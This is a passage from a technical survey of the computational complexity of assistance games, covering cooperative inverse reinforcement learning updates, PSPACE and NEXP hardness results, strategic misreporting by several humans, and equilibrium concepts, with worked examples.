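The update rule also limits how many beliefs can arise. From a given starting state, the set of remaining types determines the belief, so ten types allow at most $2^{10}-1 = 1{,}023$ beliefs. A planner can treat each combination of a state and a set of remaining types as one state of an ordinary MDP. For any fixed number of types, solving this MDP takes polynomial time, even if the game goes on forever with discounting. The undecidability of infinite-horizon POMDPs therefore does not apply to the one-human game, which can only be hard when the number of types grows.

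All of this depends on the rules of the game. Because the players share one reward, the coordinator has a single total to maximize, and neither player can gain by ignoring an optimal prescription. Because $\theta$ is fixed, the human never receives new private information. If her priorities could change, the proof would also have to show that their earlier values no longer matter. Both players must also observe the state and each other's actions, or these would not be common information.

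The result also assumes that the players have agreed on their policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair of policies as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns $\theta$. A real user has not agreed on policies with her assistant in advance, and several pairs may be equally good.

### Removing the exponential number of prescriptions

Although the hidden state is small, the coordinator has a huge number of actions. It chooses an action for each of the human's types and one for the assistant, which makes

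$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A^R|$$

combinations. With ten types and five actions for each player, this is $5^{10}\cdot 5$, or about 49 million at every step. With twenty types it is about 477 trillion.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponent in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their idea was to fix the robot's plan first and then work out the human's best response. A plan $\sigma$ consists of an action $a^R$ to take now and a further plan $v$ for each thing the human might do next. Once the plan is fixed, the human knows how the robot will respond to each of her actions, so each type can choose its best action without considering what the other types would do. If $Q(\theta,a)$ is the expected reward for type $\theta$ after action $a$ under this plan, then

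$$\max_{\delta}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q(\theta,\delta(\theta)) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\max_{a} Q(\theta,a).$$

Evaluating the left side requires searching through all prescriptions, which number 9,765,625 in the example. The right side requires checking five actions for each of ten types, or 50 values. The coordinator cannot separate the search this way when it plans one step at a time, because the robot's response to an action then depends on which other types would have taken it.

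The modified update computes the value of a plan separately for each state and type. With rewards that depend on both players' actions, it is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = \max_{a^H}\Bigl[R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a^H,a^R,s')\,\alpha_{v(a^H,s')}(s',\theta)\Bigr].$$

Malik and colleagues proved that planning backward with this update still finds an optimal policy and reduces the time and memory for each step by a factor on the order of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. The robot still has many possible plans. If it has five actions and responds only to which of five actions the human took, it has 15,625 two-step plans and about $4.7\times10^{21}$ three-step plans. Discarding plans that are never best reduces these numbers but does not guarantee that few will remain.

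Malik and colleagues tested the update on a cooking task in which only the human knows the recipe. At each step, both players add an ingredient or do nothing, and they earn 1 if they make the right dish. With two ingredients, exact planning took the following times:

| Number of recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
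| 4 | ran out of memory (16 GB) | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory (16 GB) | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard update did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues built the modified update into POMCP, an approximate method that samples possible futures. With four ingredients and four recipes, the adapted version averaged 0.63 after 30,000 samples, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP. Results varied widely for both methods.

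In the solutions, the human teaches the robot. In one game, the dish is either a sandwich made from bread and meat or a soup that also needs tomatoes. If the human wants soup, she starts with tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing on her first turn, because any ingredient she added might mislead the robot. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone. With three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right dish. When the human instead acted as if she were cooking alone, and the robot interpreted her actions that way, the pair failed up to half the time.

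The update also works for a human who makes mistakes, provided that the probability of each action depends on its value to her. In simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, success depended more on whether the human tried to teach than on whether she was perfectly rational. Pairs made the right dish more than 90% of the time when she tried to teach, even if she sometimes chose badly. When she acted as though she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she was not.

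### How much the human can express

The reduction to a POMDP shows that anyone who can solve the POMDP can solve the one-human game. It does not show that the game is hard, because the game might have a much easier solution of its own. For example, if the sister can state her exact $\theta$ before anything else happens, without losing any reward, the planner only has to solve one MDP for each type, which takes polynomial time.

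Ordinary actions can sometimes convey as much as such a statement. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. They have already stacked two blocks. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the next block, and the robot places the last one.

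Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for the first shape and assumes that the human ignores it. A human who wants the first shape must place her block at the side, while one who wants the second might put it in either place. A block at the side therefore raises the probability of the first shape only to 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top. If the human starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side. Either way they build the second shape, and a human who wanted the first cannot correct the robot.

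The problem is solved if someone who wants the second shape always starts on top, which does not reduce her reward. A block at the side then means the first shape, and the robot can respond correctly whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if this kind of reasoning gives every goal its own signals and no signal reduces the reward. They proved that the resulting policies are optimal for the whole game, however long it lasts. Their algorithm checks the conditions and finds the signals in time proportional to $|\Theta|\cdot|A^H|\cdot|A^R|$. This product is 250 in the example with ten types, although the planner also needs the values of the game with a known goal. The algorithm does not apply if one action is the best signal for two goals.

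Planning becomes hard when the human has too few signals. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, using a game in which the human sends one of $k$ signals, which only inform the assistant, and the assistant then acts once. Each of the assistant's actions satisfies some of the human's possible types, and both players earn 1 if the chosen action satisfies the actual type.

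With $k$ signals, the assistant can use at most $k$ different actions. The players can succeed for every type that at least one of these actions satisfies, because the human can send the signal for that action. If all types are equally likely, finding the best joint policy means choosing $k$ actions that together satisfy as many types as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard.

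Suppose the sister might have any of six needs, numbered 1 to 6, and can press one of two buttons. The assistant can book a package that meets needs 1, 2 and 3, another that meets 4, 5 and 6, or a third that meets 2, 3, 4 and 5. The third meets the most needs on its own, but pairing it with either of the others covers only five. The first two together cover all six. A planner can easily check every pair when there are three packages, but the number of combinations grows exponentially if the number of buttons grows along with the number of packages.

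Choosing the package that covers the most new needs at each turn achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, and the reduction extends this limit to assistance games.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also designed algorithms that reach the 63% level in a repeated version of the game, where the human may have a different $\theta$ in each round. The algorithms work because an additional signal adds less value the more signals the players already have. The human and the assistant learn separately, and their total shortfall from 63% of the best fixed joint policy's value grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. If they agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of policy, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Cutting the average shortfall per round to a tenth takes about 100 times as many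 rounds with the code and 10,000 times as many without it. These guarantees require that the sequence of preferences not be chosen in response to the players' behavior. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues left open the original assistance game, a long interaction with a fixed $\theta$.

### Long games are PSPACE-complete

For long games with a fixed $\theta$, the closest published result is in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues. The paper considers an assistant that can see a person's actions but not her goal, and proves that choosing the assistant's best actions is PSPACE-complete even if the dynamics are deterministic. Its model treats the person as part of the environment, with fixed behavior. In an assistance game, the planner also chooses the human's policy and can have her teach the assistant, which might make the problem easier. The two arguments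 below, which are new derivations and not published theorems, show that the problem remains PSPACE-complete.

The first argument places the game in PSPACE if the horizon is polynomial. The coordinator's POMDP does not prove this directly, because just listing its actions takes exponential space. But a single prescription has only $|\Theta|$ entries, so a program can generate the prescriptions one at a time. Let $B$ be the set of types still in play and $p(\theta)$ the prior probability of each type together with the starting state. Without discounting, the best expected reward from these types with $t$ steps left is

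$$W_t(s,B)=\max_{\delta,a^R}\sum_{a^H}\Bigl[\sum_{\theta\in B_{a^H}}p(\theta)R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)+\sum_{s'}P(s,a^H,a^R,s')\,W_{t-1}(s',B_{a^H})\Bigr],$$

where $B_{a^H}$ contains the types in $B$ to which $\delta$ assigns the action $a^H$, and $W_0 = 0$. A program can evaluate this formula by exploring one branch at a time, as for an ordinary POMDP. At each level it stores a state, a set of types, a prescription and some running totals, so it needs only polynomial memory.

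The second argument proves PSPACE-hardness. It reuses the problem from the POMDP proof, in which two sides take turns setting variables and the first side tries to make every clause true. In the corresponding assistance game, $\theta$ is a clause picked at random, which only the human sees. The assistant sets the first side's variables, coin flips set the second side's, and both players see each value as it is set. The human can make one claim, at any step, which earns 1 if the variable just set makes her clause true and 0 otherwise. The state records only the latest variable, its value and whether she has made her claim, so the tables stay small.

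If the first side has a winning strategy, the assistant follows it and the human claims as soon as her clause becomes true. Their expected reward is then 1.

Conversely, suppose some joint policy has an expected reward of 1. The human must then make a valid claim for every clause and every sequence of coin flips. Her behavior gives the assistant some information about her clause, but the assistant can't adapt to it in time, because before she claims it has only seen her wait, and afterward no reward remains. The values the assistant would choose if she never claimed depend only on the earlier values, so they form a single strategy for the first side. Each valid claim relies on a value set while the human was still waiting, so this strategy makes every clause true whatever the coins do, and the first side always succeeds.

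For example, suppose the clauses are "$y$ or $z$" and "not $y$ or not $z$", where a coin sets $y$ and the assistant sets $z$. If the coin is flipped first, the assistant can choose the opposite value for $z$, which makes both clauses true and gives a reward of 1. If the assistant has to choose first, it can guarantee only one clause. The other is true half the time, so the best expected reward is 3/4.

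The one-human game with a polynomial horizon is therefore PSPACE-complete, while the general Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete. Theorists believe that NEXP is strictly larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. The PSPACE-hardness proof covers only exact solutions. With $m$ clauses and $u$ coin flips, a false formula may reduce the best reward by as little as $1/(m2^u)$, so the proof doesn't establish how hard it is to get close to the optimum in long games.

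### When the assistant knows something the human doesn't

An assistant that reads bills, logs or search results often sees things its user doesn't. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) model this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. Each player receives private observations of the state, but the players still share a reward, and only the human knows $\theta$. These games can represent any two-player Dec-POMDP, so finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, even with a shared reward.

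The coordinator method still applies, but the prescriptions can become very large because they may need an entry for every private history as well as for each of the human's types. The short updates used above no longer work, because the human doesn't know exactly what the assistant knows.

Optimal behavior can also change in surprising ways. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system. It can't send a message, but it can remove entries from the list before the user sees it. The optimal policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that whichever one the user picks will work. Although removing an entry on its own destroys information, a user who knows the policy can infer that the remaining versions are compatible, which she couldn't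 learn from the full list.

Emmons and colleagues proved that at least one optimal pair of policies avoids such removals if the human sees everything the assistant sees, or if the assistant can send her unlimited free messages. They caution that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

Both results assume that the human responds optimally. In another example, one of two command options is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary tells the user which option is better, while the full manual also gives its value. Suppose the user chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e$ raised to its expected value. With the summary, she compares 4 with 0 and earns about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she compares either 1 or 7 with 0 and earns about 3.86 on average, because she picks the worthless option more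 often when the better one is worth only 1. The assistant does better by withholding the manual, even though neither player has any private information.

### Solving a game with 10<sup>400</sup> goals

Exact methods that go through every type are impractical when the goal could be any of an astronomical number of buildings. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied such a game, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with more than 20,000 possible actions and over $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had used fewer than 20 goals.

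Laidlaw and colleagues simplified the problem by fixing a model of the human first. The assistant then faces an ordinary POMDP, in which the human is part of the environment. They trained a neural network to predict the goal and the human's next action from what has happened so far. A tree search similar to AlphaZero's then uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

Separating prediction from planning greatly improved the assistant's performance. With a model of the human trained to imitate players, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. Assistants trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that has to learn prediction and action together, built at most about 7%, even after the researchers adjusted the rewards and training.

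The result depends on the human model, since the assistant learns the best response to that model rather than an optimal joint policy. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models using recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. Models that only maximized reward predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than people do. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning, which came close to people in both its actions and its building speed.

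They then tested the assistant with real players. On a five-point scale, players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant significantly reduced the number of actions players needed to finish a house. Players were especially impressed by how it learned from corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other misplaced ones.

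## What fails when several humans disagree

When the brother returns to their father's care, the assistant serves more people, and those people have different payoffs. These two changes to the assistance game usually come together, but the coordinator method still works with extra people and fails only when payoffs differ. That can happen even with one human. For example, if an online shop's assistant earns a commission on what it recommends, a customer may do better to hide how much she is willing to pay.

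### Several humans with one goal

Suppose the siblings agree on how to weigh their father's comfort against money, but each knows a fact the other doesn't. The sister knows how much he enjoys company, and the brother knows how much the family can spare. These facts are their types, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which stay fixed. All three players see the state and every action, and they receive the same reward $R(s,a^1,a^2,a^R;\theta_1,\theta_2)$.

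The coordinator now gives a prescription to each sibling. With $N$ humans, its hidden state is an element of

$$S\times\Theta_1\times\dots\times\Theta_N.$$

With 11 states and ten types per person, there are 1,100 hidden states for two humans and 11,000 for three. The number grows exponentially with $N$, but so does the reward table, which has an entry for every combination of types, so the hidden state space is never larger than the input.

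Each action rules out types only for the person who took it. From a given starting state, two humans with ten types each can thus produce at most $1{,}023^2$, or about a million, different beliefs. The memory-saving search for the one-human game also carries over, since the program only has to store a prescription and a set of remaining types for each person. With a polynomial horizon the problem is still PSPACE-complete. (Like the one-human result, this is a derivation and not a published theorem.)

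Extra people add some difficulty within that class. If one human and the assistant each act once, at the same time, a planner can try each of the assistant's actions and find each human type's best response. Two humans also have to coordinate with each other. Even if the assistant does nothing, their single step is the one-shot team decision problem, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved NP-complete.

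As in the one-human game, nobody can gain by ignoring an optimal prescription, because everyone receives the same reward.

### A prescription that one person won't follow

This guarantee fails when people have different payoffs. The coordinator can still compute the joint policy that maximizes the sum of everyone's rewards, as if that sum were a shared reward, but each person will follow their prescription only if it serves their own interests.

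The paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows the problem once it has a second human. Call the two humans Ana and Ben. Ana puts a weight of 0.7 on paperclips and 0.3 on staples, while Ben's weights are 0.45 and 0.55. To keep things simple, each of them reports a weight on paperclips between 0 and 1 instead of making sample items. The assistant takes the reports at face value and maximizes the sum of the two utilities. The true utilities are:

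| The assistant makes | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 63 | 40.5 | 103.5 |
| 90 staples | 27 | 49.5 | 76.5 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the reports are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the assistant values 90 paperclips at $90(r_A+r_B)$, 90 staples at $90(2-r_A-r_B)$, and the mixed batch of 50 each at 100. It therefore makes paperclips if $r_A+r_B$ is above 10/9 (about 1.11), staples if it is below 8/9 (about 0.89), and the mixed batch if it is in between.

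Truthful reports add up to 1.15, so the assistant makes 90 paperclips, for a combined value of 103.5. Ben gets 40.5, his worst outcome. If he reports 0 instead, the sum falls to 0.7 and the assistant makes staples, which gives him 49.5. He can do slightly better with a smaller lie, since any report between about 0.19 and 0.41 gets him the mixed batch, which is worth 50 to him.

Ana can respond by exaggerating too. If Ben reports 0 and she reports 1, the sum is 1 and the assistant makes 50 of each. Neither of them can then gain by changing their report:

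- Ana is already at the maximum. A lower report leaves the mixed batch in place as long as it is at least 8/9, and below that the assistant makes staples, which cuts her utility from 50 to 27. She can't get 90 paperclips, because the sum can't exceed 1 while Ben reports 0.
- Ben is already at the minimum. A report of up to 1/9 changes nothing, and anything higher produces 90 paperclips, which cuts his utility from 50 to 40.5. The mixed batch is his favorite outcome anyway.

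The total is now 100 instead of 103.5. Ana has lost 13 and Ben has gained 9.5. Other pairs of reports, such as 0.9 and 0, are also stable, but they all lead to the same batch. Whatever Ana reports, Ben can report a value that produces 50 of each, so no stable pair of reports can give him less. To keep Ana from getting her paperclips, he has to report at most 1/9, and she then has to report at least 7/9 to avoid staples. Both therefore misreport in every stable outcome without randomization.

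### The multi-principal assistance game

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, introduced the general case, in which one robot acts for $N$ humans whose payoffs may differ widely. They described it as no longer fully cooperative, because the robot optimizes an aggregate while each human optimizes their own utility. Extending the one-human tuple to fit this description gives

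$$M=\langle S,\{A^1,\dots,A^N,A^R\},P,\{\Theta_i,R_i\}_{i=1}^{N},W,P_0,\gamma\rangle.$$

The prior $P_0$ now covers every human's type, and only human $i$ sees $\theta_i$. Otherwise play proceeds as in the one-human game. Human $i$ maximizes the expected discounted sum of $R_i(s,a;\theta_i)$, where $a$ lists everyone's actions. The game adds a social welfare function $W$, which combines the humans' rewards into the assistant's objective. With one human and $W(R_1)=R_1$, this is the original assistance game.

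Fickinger and colleagues worked out the formal details for a version called multi-principal apprenticeship learning. It has states, actions, transitions, a starting distribution and a horizon, but no built-in reward. Each human $h$ has a private reward function and first demonstrates some behavior by following a policy $\pi_h$. A mechanism, which is a rule that turns the demonstrations into a policy, then determines the robot's policy $\pi_R$. If $V_h(\pi)$ is the expected value of a policy to human $h$, that human's utility is

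$$U_h=\alpha_h V_h(\pi_h)+(1-\alpha_h)V_h(\pi_R).$$

The weight $\alpha_h$ measures how much the demonstration itself matters to the person giving it. Ana and Ben's reports correspond to $\alpha_h=0$, because they care only about what the assistant makes. When $\alpha_h$ is larger, giving a misleading demonstration has a downside for that person, and it may be easier to keep people honest.

The choice of $W$ also matters. Fickinger and colleagues mention the sum of the rewards and their minimum. If the assistant maximized the minimum, truthful reports from Ana and Ben would lead to 50 of each, and neither could gain by lying. The total would still be 100, so this rule removes the incentive to lie but gives up the outcome with the highest sum.

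When the assistant applies $W$ also matters. The 2020 definition combines the reward functions state by state. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) apply $W$ to the humans' total rewards over the whole course of play. The two methods give the same result if $W$ is a sum, but they can differ if it is a minimum. Suppose the sister gets 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday, while the brother gets 0 and then 1. The smaller of their totals is 1, but the daily minimums add up to 0, so an assistant that takes the minimum every day assigns no value to taking turns.

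### Equilibrium in place of an optimum

Once payoffs differ, there is no single number to maximize, so game theorists look for policies that nobody wants to abandon. Let $J_i(g)$ be player $i$'s expected total reward under the joint policy $g$, and let $g_{-i}$ be the policies of everyone else. The joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if

$$J_i(g_i,g_{-i})\ge J_i(g_i',g_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $g_i'$. Reports of 1 and 0 are a Nash equilibrium between Ana and Ben when they know each other's weights and the assistant's rule is fixed.

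With private types, a policy has to specify what each type does. In a one-step game with payoffs $u_i$, a Bayes–Nash equilibrium requires every type that can occur to choose an action that is best on average over the other players' types:

$$g_i(\theta_i)\in\arg\max_{a_i}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_i(a_i,g_{-i}(\theta_{-i});\theta_i)\,\big|\,\theta_i\bigr].$$

A higher report from Ana never leads to fewer paperclips, so reporting 1 is at least as good for her as any other report, whatever Ben's weight is. She can therefore choose her report without the average, but Ben needs it because his best report depends on hers.

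In games with several steps, both definitions allow threats that nobody would carry out, because they compare whole policies from the start of the game. Suppose Ana's and Ben's weights are known, and Ben can lock away some of the wire before the assistant starts. If he does, the assistant can make only 50 of each or nothing. If the assistant's policy is to make nothing when the wire is missing, Ben leaves the wire alone and gets 40.5 instead of 0. This is a Nash equilibrium with a total of 103.5. But if Ben did lock the wire away, the assistant would make 50 of each, because that raises the total from 0 to 100. If Ben expects this, he locks the wire away and gets 50.

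Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out such threats. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, define it for games with a changing state as a pair $(g,\mu)$, where $\mu$ gives every player a belief after every possible history. The pair has to meet two conditions:

- **Sequential rationality:** after every history, including those that should never occur, each player's remaining policy is a best response given that player's belief.
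- **Consistency:** the beliefs follow from the policies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. After an event to which the policies give probability zero, a belief may be arbitrary, except that it can't include histories that the rules of the game make impossible.

Every finite game in which players remember what they have seen and done has at least one perfect Bayesian equilibrium, though players may have to randomize.

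### Four computational questions

A planner for a team looks for the best joint policy, which is always an equilibrium. When the players have different payoffs, "solving the game" can mean several things. An example simplified from Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, shows the differences. Either sibling can phone the care agency. Both siblings gain 1 if at least one calls, and each caller loses 0.2.

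This game has three equilibria. The sister calls and the brother doesn't, for payoffs of 0.8 and 1. Or the brother calls and the sister doesn't. Or each calls with probability 0.8, in which case each expects 0.8 whether they call or not. A planner might want to:

- **Find any equilibrium.** All three are correct answers to this search problem.
- **Find the best equilibrium.** This requires a criterion. If it is the total, the best equilibria are those with a single caller, which give 1.8 instead of 1.6.
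- **Decide whether an equilibrium with a given property exists.** For example, does any equilibrium give both siblings at least 0.85? Here the answer is no.
- **Guarantee a payoff against all opponents.** A sibling who calls gets 0.8 whatever the other does, and no other choice guarantees as much. This requires no assumption about how the other sibling behaves.

An answer to one of these questions may be little help with another. An algorithm that returns the equilibrium with random calls has done the first task correctly, but its output does not reveal that a better equilibrium exists. Hardness results are just as specific. A proof that the best equilibrium is hard to find says nothing about finding an arbitrary one. (A coin toss that both siblings can see would let them share the calls and expect 0.9 each, but a plain Nash equilibrium includes no such signal.)

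### Beliefs that depend on strategies

In a game with private types, an action can reveal something about the person who took it, which economists call signaling. What it reveals depends on the policy the others think that person is following.

Suppose the assistant knows Ana's weight is 0.7, but Ben's could be either 0.45 or 0.2, with equal probability. Ben can say "high" or "low". If the assistant assumes he is honest, it takes "low" to mean 0.2 and makes 50 of each item, since that gives a total of 100, compared with 99 for only staples and 81 for only paperclips. It takes "high" to mean 0.45 and makes 90 paperclips. But then Ben does better to say "low" even when his weight is 0.45, since he gets 50 instead of 40.5, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

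If the assistant instead assumes that Ben always says "low", it learns nothing about his weight from the word, whereas under the other assumption it becomes certain of it. Ben's average weight is 0.325, and 50 of each is still the best batch, with an expected total of 100 against 92.25 for paperclips and 87.75 for staples. Ben has no reason to change his answer, so this is an equilibrium. If he unexpectedly says "high", Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the assistant should believe, so the equilibrium has to specify a belief. Taking "high" to mean 0.45 works, because the assistant would then make 90 paperclips, which is worse for Ben whichever weight he has.

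A coordinator's beliefs also depend on prescriptions, but the coordinator chooses those prescriptions and knows that everyone follows them. If it changes the sister's rule, it also changes how her actions are interpreted. The other players don't know when a self-interested player deviates, so they keep interpreting that player's actions by the old rule.

Vasal and colleagues turn this into an equation. Let $b$ be the common belief about everyone's type, $\tilde\delta$ the equilibrium prescriptions, and $F$ the Bayesian update after the actions $a$. If players do not randomize, each type's action has to satisfy

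$$\tilde\delta_i(\theta_i)\in\arg\max_{a_i}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[R_i+V_i\bigl(F(b,\tilde\delta,a),\theta_i\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $V_i$ is the player's expected future reward. The prescription $\tilde\delta$ appears on both sides. On the right it determines what the others will believe, and the player can't change those beliefs by deviating. A planner therefore has to find prescriptions that are best responses to the beliefs they create, rather than just maximize the right side.

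### What common information still recovers

Part of the coordinator method still works. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) replaces the single coordinator with one virtual player for each real one. Each virtual player sees only the common information and chooses a prescription for its real player. The paper proved that the Nash equilibria of this virtual game correspond exactly to those of the original. Because the virtual players all have the same information, their game is much closer to an ordinary one with a visible state, with the common belief in place of the state.

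To work backward from the last step, Nayyar and colleagues also require that the common belief not depend on the players' past strategies. If two joint policies can both lead to the same common information, they must imply the same belief about the state and the private information. The planner can then solve a separate one-step Bayesian game for each belief, starting with the last step. Each type's action can be chosen separately in these games, which isn't possible without the condition because the whole prescription then affects the next belief.

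The condition holds, for example, if the siblings share everything they have seen and done after one day, because the information behind an action is then public by the time anyone might draw conclusions from it. It generally fails with a longer delay, unless nobody's actions affect the state or what the players learn. A multi-principal assistance game usually doesn't meet the condition, because the types stay private but influence public actions, so what people learn from an action depends on the policy behind it. The condition therefore excludes games in which an assistant has to learn what people want by observing what they do.

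Ouyang and colleagues dropped the condition. In their common-information equilibria, each player acts on their current private information and beliefs computed from common information. They showed that a backward calculation produces a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if every step has a solution. Each step requires finding strategies and consistent beliefs together, which they say is as complex as finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a two-stage game.

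A step may have no solution, because payoffs can jump when beliefs change slightly. In one example, two senders share a channel, and their messages collide if both transmit. Suppose the first sender has a message, and the second has one with probability 0.5. In the equilibrium computed for the last step, each sender transmits if it has a message, as long as the common belief that the first sender has one is below 2/3. The first sender expects a payoff of 0 in this case. Once that belief reaches 2/3, the second sender stays silent and the first sender's payoff jumps to 1. The standard proof that equilibria exist requires payoffs to vary continuously, so it does not apply.

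Ouyang and colleagues proved that common-information equilibria exist for games in which players' private information doesn't affect their own payoffs and their actions don't affect the state. In the equilibrium they construct, players ignore their private information and nobody learns anything from anyone's actions. Assistance games fall outside this class because a human's type determines that human's payoff. Ouyang and colleagues conjectured that common-information equilibria also exist in their general model, but this is false. Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, report a counterexample from 2023.

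Vasal and colleagues explain why a simplification that works for teams can fail in games. In their model, players have independent private types and see each other's actions. For any joint policy, another policy that depends only on current types and the common belief gives every player the same expected reward. A team can therefore consider only policies of this kind without losing expected reward. In a game, the new policy may not be an equilibrium even if the original was, because one player's deviation from the original policy need not correspond to a deviation by that player alone from the new one.

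Tang and colleagues therefore looked for strategy-independent ways to shorten the history. They give one condition on the shortened information that guarantees an equilibrium exists, and another that ensures the players can still achieve every Bayes–Nash payoff. They leave efficient algorithms for computing these equilibria to future work.

When belief-based equilibria exist, they can work well. Vasal and colleagues studied an endless version of the phone-call game in which each player's cost is private and fixed at either 0.2 or 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.95, a low-cost player sometimes refuses to contribute so that the other player will think their cost is high and contribute instead. In simulations, players still learned each other's costs within a few rounds from almost any starting belief. A low-cost player's average payoff per round was between 0.865 and 0.894. Two low-cost players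 could get 0.9 each by coordinating perfectly, and at most 0.81 each by contributing independently with the same probability.

That game has only two players, each with two types and two actions. One way to solve a single step for a given belief is to check every combination of the four types contributing never, always or sometimes, which gives $3^4=81$ cases. With ten types per player there would be $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, and the calculation has to cover a continuous range of beliefs.

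## Guaranteeing a result against opponents

A sibling in the phone-call game can guarantee 0.8 by calling, whatever the other sibling does or wants. As Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025) note in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, the most a player can guarantee depends only on that player's own payoffs, so a planner can assume that everyone else is trying to minimize them. This turns any general-sum game into a zero-sum game between one side and the rest. The difficulty then depends on whether each side is a single player or a team, and on whether players may randomize.

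### Two teams

Suppose the brother and the sister each get their own assistant, and the two pairs, red and blue, compete for the same carer's time. All four agents have private observations, and teammates can't always share theirs in time. Goldsmith and Mundhenk asked whether red has deterministic policies that give every red agent a positive expected reward, whatever policies blue follows. They proved that this problem is NEXP<sup>NP</sup>-complete if each team has at least two agents.

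NEXP<sup>NP</sup> contains the problems that a NEXP machine can solve with an NP oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. The machine has exponential time, so it can write exponentially long questions. The answer to a problem in this class is "yes" when there is an exponentially long certificate $y$ such that the pair $(y,z)$ passes a check for every exponentially long $z$. In the game, $y$ is red's policies and $z$ is blue's. NEXP<sup>NP</sup> contains NEXP, and theorists think it is probably larger.

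Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that the problem is in NEXP<sup>NP</sup> using a machine that guesses red's policies and then writes out a much larger game in which only blue acts. Each state of this game records the whole course of play so far, and the guessed policies determine red's actions. Each blue agent's latest observation includes all its earlier ones, so its policy needs only one entry per observation. A joint policy for blue is therefore no longer than the description of the larger game, and it can serve as a short certificate that red's guarantee fails. The machine queries the oracle to check whether blue has a joint policy that defeats the guarantee, and accepts if the answer is no.

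The lower bound uses a harder version of the tiling problem. It asks whether some valid tiling has a last row that is not the first row of any valid tiling. Red's agents have to know the first tiling, and blue's agents try to continue it with another. The game tests each team on randomly chosen cells, as before, and red's total is the sum of three scores:

- Red gets 1 if its own answers pass, and a penalty large enough to make the total negative if they ever fail.
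- Red loses 1 if blue's answers pass, and nothing if they fail.
- Red gets 1 if its tile in the last row differs from blue's tile in the same column of the first row, and 0 if they match.

If blue can continue red's tiling, red's expected total is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Otherwise, blue has to fail a check or mismatch a tile, so red's expected total is positive.

If black and white tiles must alternate on the grid of sixteen cells, the last row of any checkerboard is also the first row of another, so blue can always continue and red gets 0. Now add a gray tile that can go beside other gray tiles and below black or white ones, but can have nothing below it. Red can use a checkerboard for three rows and make the last row gray. Blue's best reply is to start with a gray row anyway. This matches red's last row but fails four of the forty checks, so red gets 1 − 36/40 = 0.1.

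Like the proof for a single team, this one fails if any agent sees both cells in a test, so each team needs at least two agents. Goldsmith and Mundhenk therefore left open the cases of one player against one or several opponents.

### One player against one opponent, or against a team

Li and colleagues determined the complexity of guaranteeing a result in games described by rules, such as a logical circuit that computes the payoffs, instead of tables. With deterministic policies, the problem is NEXP-complete for one player against one opponent and NEXP<sup>NP</sup>-complete for one player against a team. For a team against one opponent, it is NEXP-complete.

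The complexity depends on how hard it is to check a guessed policy. If there is a single opponent who remembers everything, the machine can compute the opponent's best response itself by working backward through the game tree, in time proportional to the tree's size. If the opponents are a team, finding their best response is a team decision problem, which is NP-hard even when the tree is given, so the machine needs the oracle. Competition therefore adds to the complexity of teamwork only if the opponents are also a team.

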